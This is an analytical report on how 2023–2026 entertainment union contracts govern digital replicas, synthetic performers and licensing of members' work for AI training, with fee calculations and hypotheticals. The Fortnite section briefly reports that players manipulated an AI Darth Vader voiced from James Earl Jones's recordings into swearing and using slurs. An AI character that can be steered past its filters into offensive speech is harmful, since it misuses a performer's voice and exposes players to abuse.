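These disclosures tell an actor a fair amount about a scripted part. They protect the actor less when the character converses with players, because a company can truthfully disclose that the role involves no slurs and a player can still trick the character into saying one. The actor relies on the company's filters to prevent this, and the listed disclosures don't include how those filters work.

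An employer that wants to use the replica in another game generally can't ask for consent when it first hires the performer. As in film, the rule has an exception for a planned series, here called a franchise, if the employer describes the intended use. In May 2025 the union noted that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of "franchise." A company with a long-running series would benefit from a broad definition.

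Two other exceptions matter more in games than they would in film. A company may use a replica without consent in pre-production material, such as temporary dialogue for testing a scene, if the performer has already worked on that franchise. The employers offered a session fee for this, but the union objected that performers should at least know about it. The company also doesn't have to ask the performer about an independently created replica if it comes from a third party the performer has authorized, so an actor who licenses a voice to an AI platform may have given the only permission a game company needs.

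A strike suspends consent to generate new material. During the talks, employers wanted performers to repay part of their fees before suspending it, which the union described as paying to avoid strikebreaking. But a performer can't withdraw a replica already built into a game for real-time generation, so a character can keep generating new speech while the actor who supplied its voice is on strike. The union accepted this because switching the function off might be too difficult and costly. It is still a large concession, since real-time generation is the use most like continuing to work.

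### What 300 lines cost

For dialogue generated during production, the employer owes one session fee for every 300 lines. A line averages ten words, or is a single sound such as a grunt. In its notes, the union describes the rate as "scale/portion of 300 lines," which suggests that the employer owes a second fee at the 301st line.

SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table* lists a four-hour voice session at $1,102. If the ratified contract began at the same rate, its two 3% raises bring the fee to about $1,169 from November 2026. GamesBeat reports that real-time generation costs at least 7.5 times scale.

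| Use of a voice replica | Session fees | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|
| 250 lines | 1 | $1,169 |
| 1,400 lines | 5 | $5,845 |
| 2,100 lines | 7 | $8,183 |
| 2,101 lines | 8 | $9,352 |
| Real-time generation, any number of lines | 7.5 | $8,768 |

For the 1,400-line role, benefit contributions of 17.5% add about $1,023. For a visual replica, the employer instead uses the film method, estimating how many days the performer would have worked.

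The per-line formula keeps pay roughly proportional to use, but the real-time minimum does not. If a million players each hear 20 lines from a character that converses with them, the replica speaks 20 million lines, which would cost about $78 million at the ordinary rate. No company would pay that, so some kind of flat fee was probably unavoidable. But the actor gets the same minimum whether the game has a thousand players or a hundred million. The union had earlier given up a demand for annual payments.

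The union fought harder against another flat fee, the employers' proposal to buy unlimited scripted dialogue for three years at six times scale. It replied that a company would offer this only when it expected to need more than six sessions' worth of material, so the performers who would have earned most would lose and nobody else would gain. A performer who records 40 sessions for a game could have been paid for only six. The law firms' accounts of the ratified contract mention no such buyout.

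Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a performer's replica and how it calculated the pay. Without the report, an actor would have to play a game that may last a hundred hours and guess which lines were generated. Frankfurt Kurnit warns employers that they will need to track their use of replicas carefully. The report is much less informative for real-time generation, because most of the conversations may take place after the 90 days and the fee doesn't depend on them.

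If the report reveals a violation, the performer may get little besides money. The employers' last offer limited arbitrators in AI disputes to awarding damages, a term the union had already tentatively accepted. Under that limit, an arbitrator could not order a company to remove a voice from a game.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players. His voice came from an AI model of James Earl Jones, who voiced the character in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Jones had agreed to this kind of use. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* reports that Jones signed a deal with Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, covering archived recordings.

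Players soon got the character to swear and use slurs in Jones's voice, and Epic had to issue a fix, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*. Nobody had written or recorded those lines, and it is hard to imagine Jones approving them.

On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The charge alleged that Llama had replaced union work "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain," according to Newsday. In a statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. But it pointed out that other members had imitated Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games, and said it had to protect its right to bargain over technology that replaced them.

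Jones could decide how his voice was used, but his permission did not settle whether an employer had to negotiate before giving a machine work that other actors used to do. The right to bargain belonged to the union and protected people who had no claim to the voice. Proskauer, a firm that represents employers, also saw the dispute as being about process rather than technology.

Llama could reasonably have argued that the AI Vader was a new product feature that replaced nobody, since no actor can hold live conversations with all of a game's players. The union could have replied that actors had been supplying Vader's lines in games for years and that the AI version made those recording sessions unnecessary. This is the *Fibreboard* argument again, and a ruling would have been useful well beyond games.

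Gaming Amigos (2025), a small gaming site, reported that the charge had been dropped soon after members ratified the new contract, and inferred that the two events were connected. That is plausible, since the union had by then bargained over real-time generation with the industry, but the legal question remains unresolved.

The new contract would not necessarily have helped the actors who imitate Vader. If Respeecher supplied the voice with Jones's authorization, Epic might not have had to ask for consent again, because of the exception for third parties. The real-time minimum could apply if Jones had worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract recently enough to meet the three-year test. But that money would go to Jones's estate, and actors whose imitations are no longer needed get nothing under the replica rules.

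In April 2026 Epic made the technology available to people who build their own *Fortnite* games, letting them add AI characters that converse using Google's Gemini and voices from ElevenLabs. The replica rules do not cover a character whose voice belongs to no identifiable performer.

### One yogurt commercial after another

An advertiser usually knows what it wants a replica to do, so the 2025 commercials contract can tie consent to a concept for a commercial. The contract defines a replica as a computer program that can independently generate new performances and is made "in whole or in part" from a performer's voice, image or performance. This definition omits the game contract's test of whether the result is identifiable.

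Read literally, this would make a general voice generator a replica of every actor whose recordings helped to train it. The parties probably didn't intend that, because they wrote a separate rule on training. They also limited the replica rules to uses that would make the actor a principal performer or an extra in the commercial. It is hard to say that a use does this if nobody could connect the actor with the result.

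A producer of commercials needs a performer's consent both to create a replica and to use it. The producer must make commercially reasonable efforts to ask at least 48 hours before recording a performance for a replica, or 24 hours before if it hired the performer late. If it first asks on the day and the performer refuses in good faith, it may dismiss the performer but must pay for the day. In at least this situation, the performer is better off than a film actor, who can lose the job for refusing a scan during hiring.

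The contract gives an example of how consent to use a replica works. A performer appears in a yogurt commercial and agrees that a replica may float in a later one "to represent the lightness of advertiser's yogurt." The producer may then generate the performer flying or riding a magic carpet, because both convey lightness. The producer needs new consent to show the performer meditating on a mountain, or to use only the replica's voice in a demonstration that won't be broadcast.

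A "reasonably specific" description can be fairly loose, at least in advertising. One sentence about floating covers many different performances, and the same consent can extend to several commercials if they promote the same product line for the same advertiser. Production must begin while the producer still has the right to run the original commercial, generally within 24 months. An arbitrator interpreting the same phrase in the film contract might be stricter, because a film character has a storyline and a reputation that could be damaged, but a studio would certainly cite the magic carpet example from the advertising contract.

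The performer must explicitly consent to changes to hair color and other physical traits, to appearing nude or partly nude, and to anything that could offend a reasonable person. A company that let players talk with a character would have trouble guaranteeing that the character never said anything offensive without the performer's consent.

The producer pays 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which the replica performs, plus the use and holding fees that a human performance would have earned. (A holding fee keeps the commercial available between runs.) It may credit one of the session fees against the use fees. Rate sheets from SAG-AFTRA (2025) give a top session fee of $822.30, which a 4% raise in April 2026 brought to about $855. If the new yogurt commercial runs on streaming platforms for 13 weeks, the calculation is:

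| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1.5 session fees | $1,283 |
| Streaming use, 13 weeks | $3,000 |
| Credit for one session fee | −$855 |
| **Performer's pay, before any holding fee** | **$3,428** |

A separate scanning day would add $855. As in film, the producer owes no additional session pay if the performer's original fee already covered the work. The use fees make this formula more generous than the one for games. If the commercial runs for a year, the streaming fee rises from $3,000 to $10,000, whereas a game performer earns nothing more under the minimums when a conversing character becomes popular.

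Commercial performers can also have their replicas deleted. The producer may keep a replica while it has the right to run the commercial, or for 24 months from consent if it never makes one. After that, unless the performer consents in writing to an extension, the producer must delete every copy and certify within 90 days that it has done so. It may keep the finished commercials. Any strike under the commercials contract suspends consent to create new performances, with no exception like the one for game characters that converse.

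### Canada borrows the American definitions

ACTRA, the main Canadian union for screen performers in English, has an agreement with producers that runs from January 26, 2025 to December 31, 2027, according to ACTRA, CMPA and AQPM's *Independent Production Agreement* (2025). Its replica rules resemble the American ones. In its summary for members, ACTRA (2025) said that producers must get performers' signed consent and give a reasonably specific description of the use. Time spent creating a replica during a workday counts as work. ACTRA also said that performers called in only to make a replica will be "appropriately compensated," which is vaguer than the American rule of a day's pay.

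Canadian performers may have stronger rights than American performers over changes made after filming. ACTRA Toronto's *Best Practices Guide* (2025) tells members that a producer who uses AI to change their voice or face in postproduction must get their consent and pay them. The American film contract sets no minimum fee for alterations and exempts a long list of changes from consent. But American unions' plain-language summaries have left out important exceptions, and the ACTRA guide may also omit some. A member would need to check the agreement itself to know whether a minor change, such as removing a blemish, requires payment.

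In British Columbia, performers work under a separate contract, UBCP/ACTRA's *2025-2028 B.C. Master Production Agreement* (2026). The union's guide to the AI terms, *Artificial Intelligence FAQs*, says the definitions follow SAG-AFTRA's for consistency across North America. It describes an "engagement-based" replica as one that the performer "physically participates" in creating while working on a production.

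Hollywood amended this wording in 2026 to cover replicas made without a scan. A producer in Vancouver can still argue that an actor who was never scanned didn't physically participate. The producer can also cite the American amendment, since it suggests that the old wording needed changing.

### The UK is still bargaining

The British performers' union, Equity, has been trying to get similar terms from Pact, the trade body for film and television producers. Their last agreement was negotiated in 2021, two years before Hollywood's first AI clauses. In December 2025, Equity asked members who had worked under the agreement whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set. Screen Daily reported that 75% of the 7,746 eligible members voted, and 99% of those, roughly 5,750 people, said they would refuse.

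The ballot was only indicative, so Equity would have needed a formal one before calling for industrial action. It still seems to have worked as a threat. Pact sent improved AI wording on January 19, 2026, the day of Equity's deadline, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Equity said the vote had "focused the minds of producers," but that the offer didn't cover everything it had asked for, Vibe 107.6 reported.

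The American actors' deal in June then gave Equity a specific standard to demand. The Canary (2026) reported that the union wanted Pact to agree to the same AI provisions, and Wiggin (2026), a British law firm, quoted it as saying it would "accept no less than the global industry standard." Those provisions include the rule on replicas made without a scan and a requirement to get consent before dubbing a performer into another language. If Equity gets them, British performers will have a more up-to-date definition than their colleagues in British Columbia. The two sides were still negotiating in June 2026, so a British actor asked to be scanned had to rely on the law and on whatever an agent could write into the individual contract.

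## When may a wholly AI-made performer take a human role?

The replica rules depend on a real performer who can refuse or ask for more money. When a studio generates a performer from scratch, no such person exists, so under the actors' contracts the union negotiates instead. The contracts' term for a generated performer is "synthetic performer," shortened to "Synthetic" in the 2026 film and television deal.

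### Four requirements

The 2023 memorandum between SAG-AFTRA and the studios sets four requirements, and a figure has to meet all of them:

| Requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The studio intends it to look like a human performer, and it does, but nobody can recognize it as a particular one | Cartoon characters and lookalikes of real actors |
| No human voices it | Generated figures that speak with an actor's voice |
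| It is not a digital replica | Copies that have their own consent rules |
| The studio has not hired anyone to play the role in that film | Digital characters that an actor performs, as in performance capture |

The requirements on voices, replicas and hired actors are all meant to identify cases where the union doesn't need to bargain over a lost job, because a human already has a job in the role or a right to refuse the use.

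Because of the voice requirement, though, a studio could generate a photorealistic detective, hire an actor for the voice, and owe the union no notice under this rule. The on-camera job would still be gone, and one voice actor might speak for several generated characters.

Under the 2023 terms, a producer using a figure that met the definition had to notify the union and bargain only if the figure replaced someone "who would have been engaged under this Agreement in a human role." The two sides would bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any," so a producer could negotiate in good faith and still pay nothing. The memorandum set no deadline for the notice.

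The studios also kept their freedom to generate non-human characters, which they had "customarily" done without hiring performers. This plainly covers a dragon. An android that looks like a person is harder to classify, because the contract doesn't define "human role." A studio could argue that an android isn't human. The union could reply, with more support from the wording, that the exemption depends on custom and that studios have customarily hired people to play androids.

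### Another actor's eyes

A generated face can resemble nobody as a whole and still have one actor's eyes. The 2023 film contract has a separate rule for this, which applies only if:

- the producer intends to create such a face, and does
- viewers can recognize its eyes, nose, mouth or ears as a specific performer's
- the producer got that result by putting both the performer's name and the facial feature in the prompt

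The producer must then get the performer's consent and bargain over the use. If the prompt combines one actor's eyes with another's mouth, both must consent. The First Amendment exception for replicas applies here too.

Because the rule depends on the prompt, it is easy to avoid. A producer could upload a photograph instead of typing a name, or describe the actor as "the lead in" a certain film. The rule also doesn't cover a famous walk or haircut, because neither is a facial feature. The producer holds the record of the prompts, and that record is harder to interpret when software writes the prompts. An actor who recognizes their own nose on a synthetic performer may therefore have no way to prove how it was produced.

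The rule could also weaken the union's position, because once a producer has bargained with the actor, the contract requires "no additional discussion with the Union." A studio might pay to use one actor's eyes, for which the contract sets no minimum fee, and avoid negotiating with the union over the rest of the AI-made performer. The Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 deal describes no change to this rule, so it is unclear whether a studio could also use the rule to avoid the new protections.

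The 2025 commercials contract closes some of these gaps. It requires consent if the producer used the performer's name or any image, photograph or recording in the prompt, even if no facial feature is recognizable. The performer must also receive at least the minimum session fee.

### What producers agreed to in 2026

The new film and television terms start with a principle "strongly favoring human performances." The producers also agreed that humans would continue to do the work the contract covers, and TheWrap reported that they promised to use union performers "overwhelmingly." These commitments would matter most if a studio tried to replace much of a cast, but they don't give an arbitrator a rule for deciding whether the studio may generate a single minor character, such as a waiter.

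For a single role, the key provision is that producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer where a human would otherwise have performed, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Sances (2026) called the terms "ironclad limits," and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI performers "must bring" this value. But the union's own statement, reproduced in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), used the weaker "do not intend."

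A statement of intent should be read as binding the studio even if its plans later change, though a studio could argue that the statement only had to be true when made. The union may take a violation of any of these commitments to arbitration, and an arbitrator would have little to enforce if the statement were only a prediction. The clause still allows a producer to use the synthetic performer if the producer can show the required value.

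The producer must show that value in comparison with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica is the most demanding part of the test. The union's chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that between replicas and synthetic performers there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities." The main difference is that a replica is based on a member who has consent rights and is generally owed pay.

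The parties didn't define "significant additional value," according to TheWrap's sources. The clause refers to value "to the motion picture," which suggests something viewers would see or hear, though a studio might argue that saving money also makes a film more valuable. If savings counted, almost any synthetic performer would qualify, and the comparison with a replica would have little effect. A director's artistic preference is harder to decide, because arbitrators will be reluctant to rule on taste.

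Producers also accepted a "strict notice and bargaining schedule," according to the summary, which lists no deadlines. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month altogether. That delay could disrupt a production that has already booked its cast and locations, but it is less of a deterrent when the studio generates an AI performer in postproduction, with months left before release.

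If the two sides can't agree, the union may seek damages that are not "necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned. For a role that would have taken an actor three days, that is $3,849 at the minimum rate. If damages were limited to that amount, a studio that broke the contract would pay about the same as one that hired the actor. A larger award could deter studios, but the word "necessarily" leaves the amount to the arbitrator, and labor arbitrators usually compensate for losses instead of punishing employers. The 2023 terms limited remedies to money, and the summary lists only damages, so the union probably can't have a synthetic performer removed from a film.

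### Tilly Norwood and the rejected tax

In 2025, many actors objected to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the London studio Particle6. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) reports that Emily Blunt called the idea "really, really scary" and Natasha Lyonne wanted guilds to boycott any agency that worked with Norwood. SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character trained on performers' work without permission or pay. It also warned signatories that they would have to give notice and bargain if they used a synthetic performer.

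Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, says Norwood creates work for people in Hollywood and doesn't take actors' jobs (CBS News, *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*). But a film could create work for writers and effects artists while an actor loses work.

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the union to propose a "Tilly tax," which would require a production using a synthetic performer to pay a fund whatever it would have paid a member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios weren't yet using synthetic performers. The two sides agreed on the "significant additional value" test instead.

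A tax would have been easier to enforce, because nobody would have had to argue about value. But it would also have allowed any studio willing to pay to replace an actor without giving a reason. The 2026 test requires a reason, though a studio with a good enough one may owe little or nothing. Crabtree-Ireland argues that not knowing how an arbitrator will rule is "itself a deterrent." That seems right for a cautious studio with a large release at stake, but is less convincing for a company that expects the damages to be small.

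In July 2026, after the members had ratified the deal, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama about an AI being with "no real body" and "no childhood." Godal (2026) pointed out in *KI-skapt skuespiller genererer debatt* that Norwood got the part from the company that created the character. The head of the Norwegian actors' union told the same newspaper that Norwood didn't qualify for membership. SAG-AFTRA responded to the announcement by saying that "audiences aren't interested in watching computer-generated content" without human experience behind it, according to The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*. The film was still unreleased on September 30, when KYMA published *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026).

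The actors' contract would apply to *Misaligned* only if a signatory produced it. Even then, the producer would have a better case than most for using a synthetic performer. It could argue that an AI being is not a human role, or that casting an actual AI as an AI creates value that no actor or replica could. Crabtree-Ireland has given a "synthetic" character as an example of why a producer might want a synthetic performer. The union could respond that human actors have played artificial beings for decades, but films like this are probably the most likely to pass the test.

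### Members who wanted a firmer line

Some actors had opposed any rule that allowed synthetic performers, and this was a major objection among members who voted against the contract in 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023). Justine Bateman, a former member of the union's national board, wanted the union to block synthetic performers entirely and told members to vote yes only "if they don't want to work anymore." Crabtree-Ireland conceded in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language* that the deal wasn't perfect and that members had reason to worry about AI.

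Critics raised the objection again in 2026. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, said in the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* that the contract "normalizes" replicas and synthetic performers. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reported that other critics in the union found the new standard too vague and expected studios to test it. The union can't strike over AI until 2030.

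Slavin is right that the contract provides a lawful way to use synthetic performers. But without these terms, a studio could have used one and left the union to argue under general labor law that the studio had a duty to bargain. Winning a ban would probably have required another strike, and fewer than a fifth of eligible members voted on the deal. The critics have a better argument about the four-year term, which binds the union to an untested standard until 2030.

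### A price in advertising

The commercials contract already contains something close to a Tilly tax. Its definition of a synthetic performer resembles the one in the film contract but omits the requirement that no one be employed in the role. It also specifies that "performer" has always referred "only to humans."

An advertiser may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy." If it does, it must pay the union's health and retirement plans what a human would have earned. This is a firmer promise than the film producers made, and it addresses the most likely motive. The word "materially" makes the rule strict, since cost could be only one of several reasons and still count. That motive is hard to prove, because an advertiser can always say that it preferred the generated face.

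Even an advertiser with a good reason has to pay when a synthetic performer appears beside a human principal. It owes 1.5 session fees and benefit contributions on them, plus the use and holding fees a human would have earned. The payment is due within 30 days of the first airing and apparently also goes to the benefit plans, since there is no performer to receive it. For a commercial that runs on streaming platforms for 13 weeks, the most natural reading of the clause produces these costs, before any holding fee:

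| Item | Synthetic performer | Member's replica |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 session fees | $1,283 | $1,283 |
| Streaming use, 13 weeks | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Credit for one session fee | None | −$855 |
| Benefit contributions at 23.5% | $301 | $805 |
| **Cost to the advertiser** | **$4,584** | **$4,233** |

The synthetic performer costs $351 more, mainly because the clause omits the credit that applies to replicas. An advertiser who only wants to save on fees has no reason to choose one over a member's replica, but might still prefer it because no performer has to consent to a new script.

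If every performer in the commercial is synthetic, the contract sets no fixed payment. The advertiser and the union must instead negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any." Oddly, an advertiser that replaces the whole cast might therefore owe nothing, while one that replaces a single actor owes a fixed amount. The rule against replacing people to save money gives the union some leverage, because an advertiser that generated the whole cast for that reason would owe what the humans would have earned.

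### A fall nobody could survive

Suppose a film opens with a courier who falls from an exploding plane, hits the sea and swims away. The courier appears only in this scene, and the studio generates the whole performance with AI.

The studio would first argue that the value test doesn't apply, because no human could have performed the fall. The union could reply that the role is the whole character of the courier, and that the studio would otherwise have hired someone to play it. Filmmakers have long shown impossible stunts by filming a performer in the survivable parts and using effects for the rest.

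The synthetic performer has obvious value compared with a live actor because it can hit the water at any speed. But a replica of a real actor can do the same, so the studio would need another reason to use a synthetic performer instead, such as wanting a face that no viewer had ever seen. The union would probably win against that argument, because thousands of actors are unknown to the public.

In this case, the comparison with a replica would help keep a human connected to the role, but the member whose replica replaced the synthetic performer might gain very little. The exemption for dangerous activities would let the studio use the replica for the fall without paying the member or getting their consent for that use. The member could be paid for the swim afterward if it wasn't dangerous enough for the exemption.

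### A cheaper crowd

Pierrepont reports that replacing some background roles with AI could appeal to lower-budget productions because it would save on salaries, scheduling and insurance. If a film needs 300 stadium spectators for one day and the studio generates all of them, it avoids $19,635 in minimum wages, since the contract's terms would have covered 85 background actors at $231 each.

The rule against filling those 85 places with *replicas* doesn't mention synthetic performers, so the union has to rely on the notice and value rules. The studio could argue that the notice duty covers only principal roles, because the 2023 rule requires notice when a synthetic figure replaces a "performer," while the same memorandum usually calls extras "background actors" and puts their replica rules in a separate section. In the commercials contract, "performer" expressly includes extras.

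Even so, the union's interpretation is more persuasive. The film clause's stated purpose is to address the effect on "employment under this Agreement," and background acting is such employment. It would also be strange to prohibit a studio from filling the 85 places with copies of consenting extras but let it fill them with wholly AI-made performers.

If the value test applies, the studio's case is weak. Real extras can cheer in a stadium, and the only clear advantage of the generated ones is that they cost less. The studio could argue that it spent the savings on a better final scene, but then the added value came from the money, not the synthetic performers. The case against an advertiser that did the same would be even simpler, because its contract forbids replacing people to save money.

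The studio probably doesn't have to notify the union about the other 215 spectators. Even if it had hired people to play them, it would not have engaged them under the union's terms, so generating them doesn't replace anyone the notice rule protects. Studios have also filled the back rows for years with conventional effects software, which the contract doesn't count as generative AI.

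## Can these contracts control the use of members' work to train AI?

SAG-AFTRA's complaint that Tilly Norwood's makers trained the character on performers' work could apply to many AI systems. Studios own most Hollywood scripts and films, so a union might hope to control training through its contract with the studios.

Neither the writers nor the film actors won control over the use of their work to train AI in 2023. The actors got regular meetings with the studios, where they could ask for payment. In paragraph F of Article 72, the writers reserved what the WGA describes as the right to assert that the union contract or other law prohibits using their material to train AI. Reynolds treated training on copyrighted work as a frustration for the guild separate from the pay and credit rules it had just won.

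A reservation of rights preserves a claim without deciding whether it is valid. If a writer had found their script in a training set in 2024, nothing in Article 72 would have expressly prohibited that use. The guild would have had to base its case on older parts of the contract or on copyright law.

### Six conditions for a notice

Before the 2026 talks, the writers wanted a formula for paying them when a studio licensed their work to an AI company. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* reported that people on the studios' side said the demand would face significant pushback. The guild instead got a right to written notice of a license, under the new paragraph G.2 in the WGA memorandum, but a company must send it only if the license meets every condition below.

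| Condition | A case that falls outside it |
|---|---|
| The company "grants a license" | The studio trains a model itself, or an outsider scrapes the scripts from the web |
| The license goes to a "non-affiliated third party" | The studio gives its scripts to an AI developer with the same parent company |
| The license provides for compensation to the company | The studio lets a developer use its scripts for nothing |
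| It covers "literary material covered by this Agreement" | The studio licenses only scripts written under another union's contract |
| The developer will train a "public-facing commercially available" GAI system | The developer builds a private model for the studio's own staff |
| The purpose is "creating new outputs" | The developer trains a model only to detect copied passages |

The exemption for affiliates matters most at companies that make both films and AI. The employers listed in the memorandum include Amazon Studios and Apple Development, whose parent companies both develop AI models. If Amazon's studio gave Amazon's model developers every script it owns, this clause would not require notice. It would require notice from a studio with no AI business if an outside developer paid for the same use of its scripts.

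The guild can still raise the subject at its twice-yearly meetings with each company. But those meetings cover the company's use of GAI "in motion picture development and production," and a studio could argue that training a general chatbot is neither.

A studio might avoid the compensation condition by bartering. Shares in the AI company would probably count as compensation, but free access to its software is more arguable. Studios may most often grant unpaid licenses by accident. If a development executive uploads a script to a chatbot whose standard terms let the vendor train on uploads, the vendor has permission to use the script but the studio has received no money, so the guild receives no notice.

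A system must also be public-facing and commercially available. A script generator sold only to other studios is commercial, but the public can't use it. A studio could argue that a free research model isn't commercial. It is unclear what happens if a developer trains a private model and starts selling it to the public a year later. The guild would have to show that the license was for this purpose from the start, or that the studio granted a new one.

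The parties also didn't define training. A developer can connect a chatbot to a searchable library of scripts without changing the model. The chatbot could then draw on those scripts in its answers, and the studio could say that nobody had trained a model on them.

### Scripts and finished films

A company that makes a video generator wants films more than screenplays. The WGA tells members that the new clause covers scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts," but paragraph G.2 expressly covers only literary material. The guild can argue that a film contains its screenplay's dialogue and story, so a license to train on the film is also a license to train on the script. A studio would answer that the same paragraph uses "motion picture" as a separate term. The studio's reading is closer to the wording, but the guild's makes more sense for a clause about training AI.

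The guild's web page also says that the notice must include any remuneration for writers. But the clause itself mentions remuneration only as a topic to discuss at a meeting, as WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* correctly states.

### What the guild can do with a notice

If a studio licenses 2,000 guild scripts to a chatbot company for $20 million, its duty to notify the guild arises when it "grants" the license. The clause sets no deadline, so the studio can sign first and write to the guild later. The clause doesn't require the notice to list the scripts or state the price.

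The guild may then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any," under a suitable confidentiality agreement. The studio only has to "discuss," whereas the actors' rule on synthetic performers requires a producer to bargain. A studio that attends, answers questions and offers the writers nothing has probably met its obligation.

If the studio never sends the notice, the guild can file a grievance, and an arbitrator could order the studio to disclose the license and hold the meeting. Damages would be harder to win. The writers had no right to a share of the $20 million, so the guild would struggle to show that they lost money because the studio didn't send the notice.

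General labor law may give the guild further rights. Paragraph G preserves both sides' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, including the guild's right to information it needs to enforce Article 72. The guild could use that right to request a copy of the license. It could also argue that payment for reusing a script is a form of wages, which would make it a mandatory subject of bargaining. A studio would reply that selling rights in property it owns is a business decision. The parties left this question unresolved.

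### Two studio deals and a newspaper's

The two best-known partnerships between studios and AI companies predate the clause, and neither would clearly have triggered it. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, which makes video generators, train a custom model on the studio's film and television library. Lionsgate wanted the model for its own filmmakers, so it was not public-facing. A year later, trade publications reported that the project was struggling, partly because one studio's library was too small to train a capable model.

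In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short clips with more than 200 Disney characters. The partnership had collapsed by the time the writers settled in April 2026, TheWrap noted.

If the new clause had applied, Disney could have argued that permission to depict a character is not a license to train on scripts. The guild could have replied that a model can't depict a character without training on material about it. Even if that argument had succeeded, the guild would have had to show that the license covered its own members' scripts, and animation writers often work under the Animation Guild's contract instead.

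The French newspaper *Le Monde*, which licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, shares a quarter of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists, an arrangement the Hollywood writers did not get. French journalists started from a better position because a 2019 law already entitled them to a fair share of what online platforms pay publishers for news, with the amount negotiated at each company. The same share of the $20 million script license would give the writers $5 million, but they may receive nothing under paragraph G.2.

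### The actors' and directors' versions

Film and television actors agreed to nearly the same terms as the writers. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must notify SAG-AFTRA when it grants a paid license to an unaffiliated company to train a public, commercial generative AI system. The producer must then meet with the union on request to discuss the license and any remuneration.

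The actors' clause differs from the writers' mainly in the material it covers. It applies to "performances in photography and/or soundtrack," which plainly includes finished films. A studio that licensed its library to an AI video developer would therefore have to notify the actors, even if it maintained that it owed the writers no notice.

The directors' 2026 deal also requires notice of such licenses. Jackson Lewis groups this requirement with the contract's other "transparency obligations" and mentions no payment.

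### A union veto in advertising

SAG-AFTRA had already won much more from advertisers in its 2025 commercials contract. The union's *Member Message Commercials Contracts MOA* describes the terms as the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI models. Under the contract, producers need the union's consent to train a generative AI system on the "results and proceeds" of performers' services, or to authorize anyone else to do so.

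This wording removes most of the writers' exceptions. The producer needs consent to train its own model or to supply an affiliate, whether or not anyone pays or the public will ever use the system. An advertising agency that uploaded a performer's recordings to a voice tool, under terms that let the vendor train on them, would probably break the contract. The wording still doesn't cover scraping by an outsider, because the producer hasn't authorized it.

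The union decides whether to consent to training, whereas each performer decides whether to consent to a digital replica. A performer who objects to training can't stop it if the union agrees, and one who would accept payment for it can't give the producer permission alone. A practical argument for this is that a training set may contain thousands of performances, so a developer could drop the few people who refused. But the clause doesn't set a price or specify how the union should decide and who should get the money.

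The training rule is weakest when a producer sells old commercials, because the producer may still transfer its rights and is then no longer responsible for the rule. Under the contract's standard transfer form, the buyer promises to follow the contract's "other relevant provisions," which should include the training rule. The form is written for transfers of exclusive rights, so a producer could not easily pass off an ordinary training license as a sale. But the form expressly entitles the union to a court order only for unpaid fees, so if a buyer trained a model on the commercials, the union would have to rely on the buyer's general promise.

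Violations will be hard to find, since nobody can tell by listening which recordings a voice generator learned from. Two general rules in the commercials contract help a little. In a dispute, the producer must let the union inspect relevant production records. The four-year limit on most claims starts only when the performer knows, or should know, of the claim.

Advertisers probably conceded more because they had less to lose. They earn their money from the products they advertise, and their right to run a commercial usually ends within about two years unless they negotiate an extension. A studio's film library can earn money for decades, and giving a union a veto over licensing it would mean giving up control of one of the studio's main assets.

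### Game recordings

Frankfurt Kurnit describes the video game contract's rules on replicas in detail but doesn't describe a separate one on training. The replica rules still restrict some training, because a company can't train a model to speak in one actor's recognizable voice without that actor's consent.

A company could instead train a general voice model on recordings from hundreds of actors and use it to create voices that nobody recognizes. The actors would have helped build a substitute for themselves, probably with no right under the replica rules to refuse or be paid. A veto like the one in advertising would prevent this.

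### Why the writers settled for notice

The writers' union has not explained directly why it accepted notice without payment, but WGA East says it accepted a four-year contract in order to rescue the health fund. The union projects that the deal will bring the fund another $321 million, of which $280 million is new money from the companies. An insider told TheWrap that the two sides turned to the health plan immediately. This suggests that the guild used its bargaining power on the health fund and had little left to win a licensing formula that the studios were determined to resist.

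Agreeing to a small standard fee could also have hurt the guild's legal position, because the studios could then have said that the guild had accepted their right to license the scripts. Notice does not weaken the claim the guild reserved in 2023. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studio companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI companies from stealing writers' work, and it has since backed copyright owners in court.

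The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary of the deal light on AI and said that licensing would become only "slightly more onerous" for studios. That is a fair description of the burden on a studio, since a letter and a meeting take little effort.

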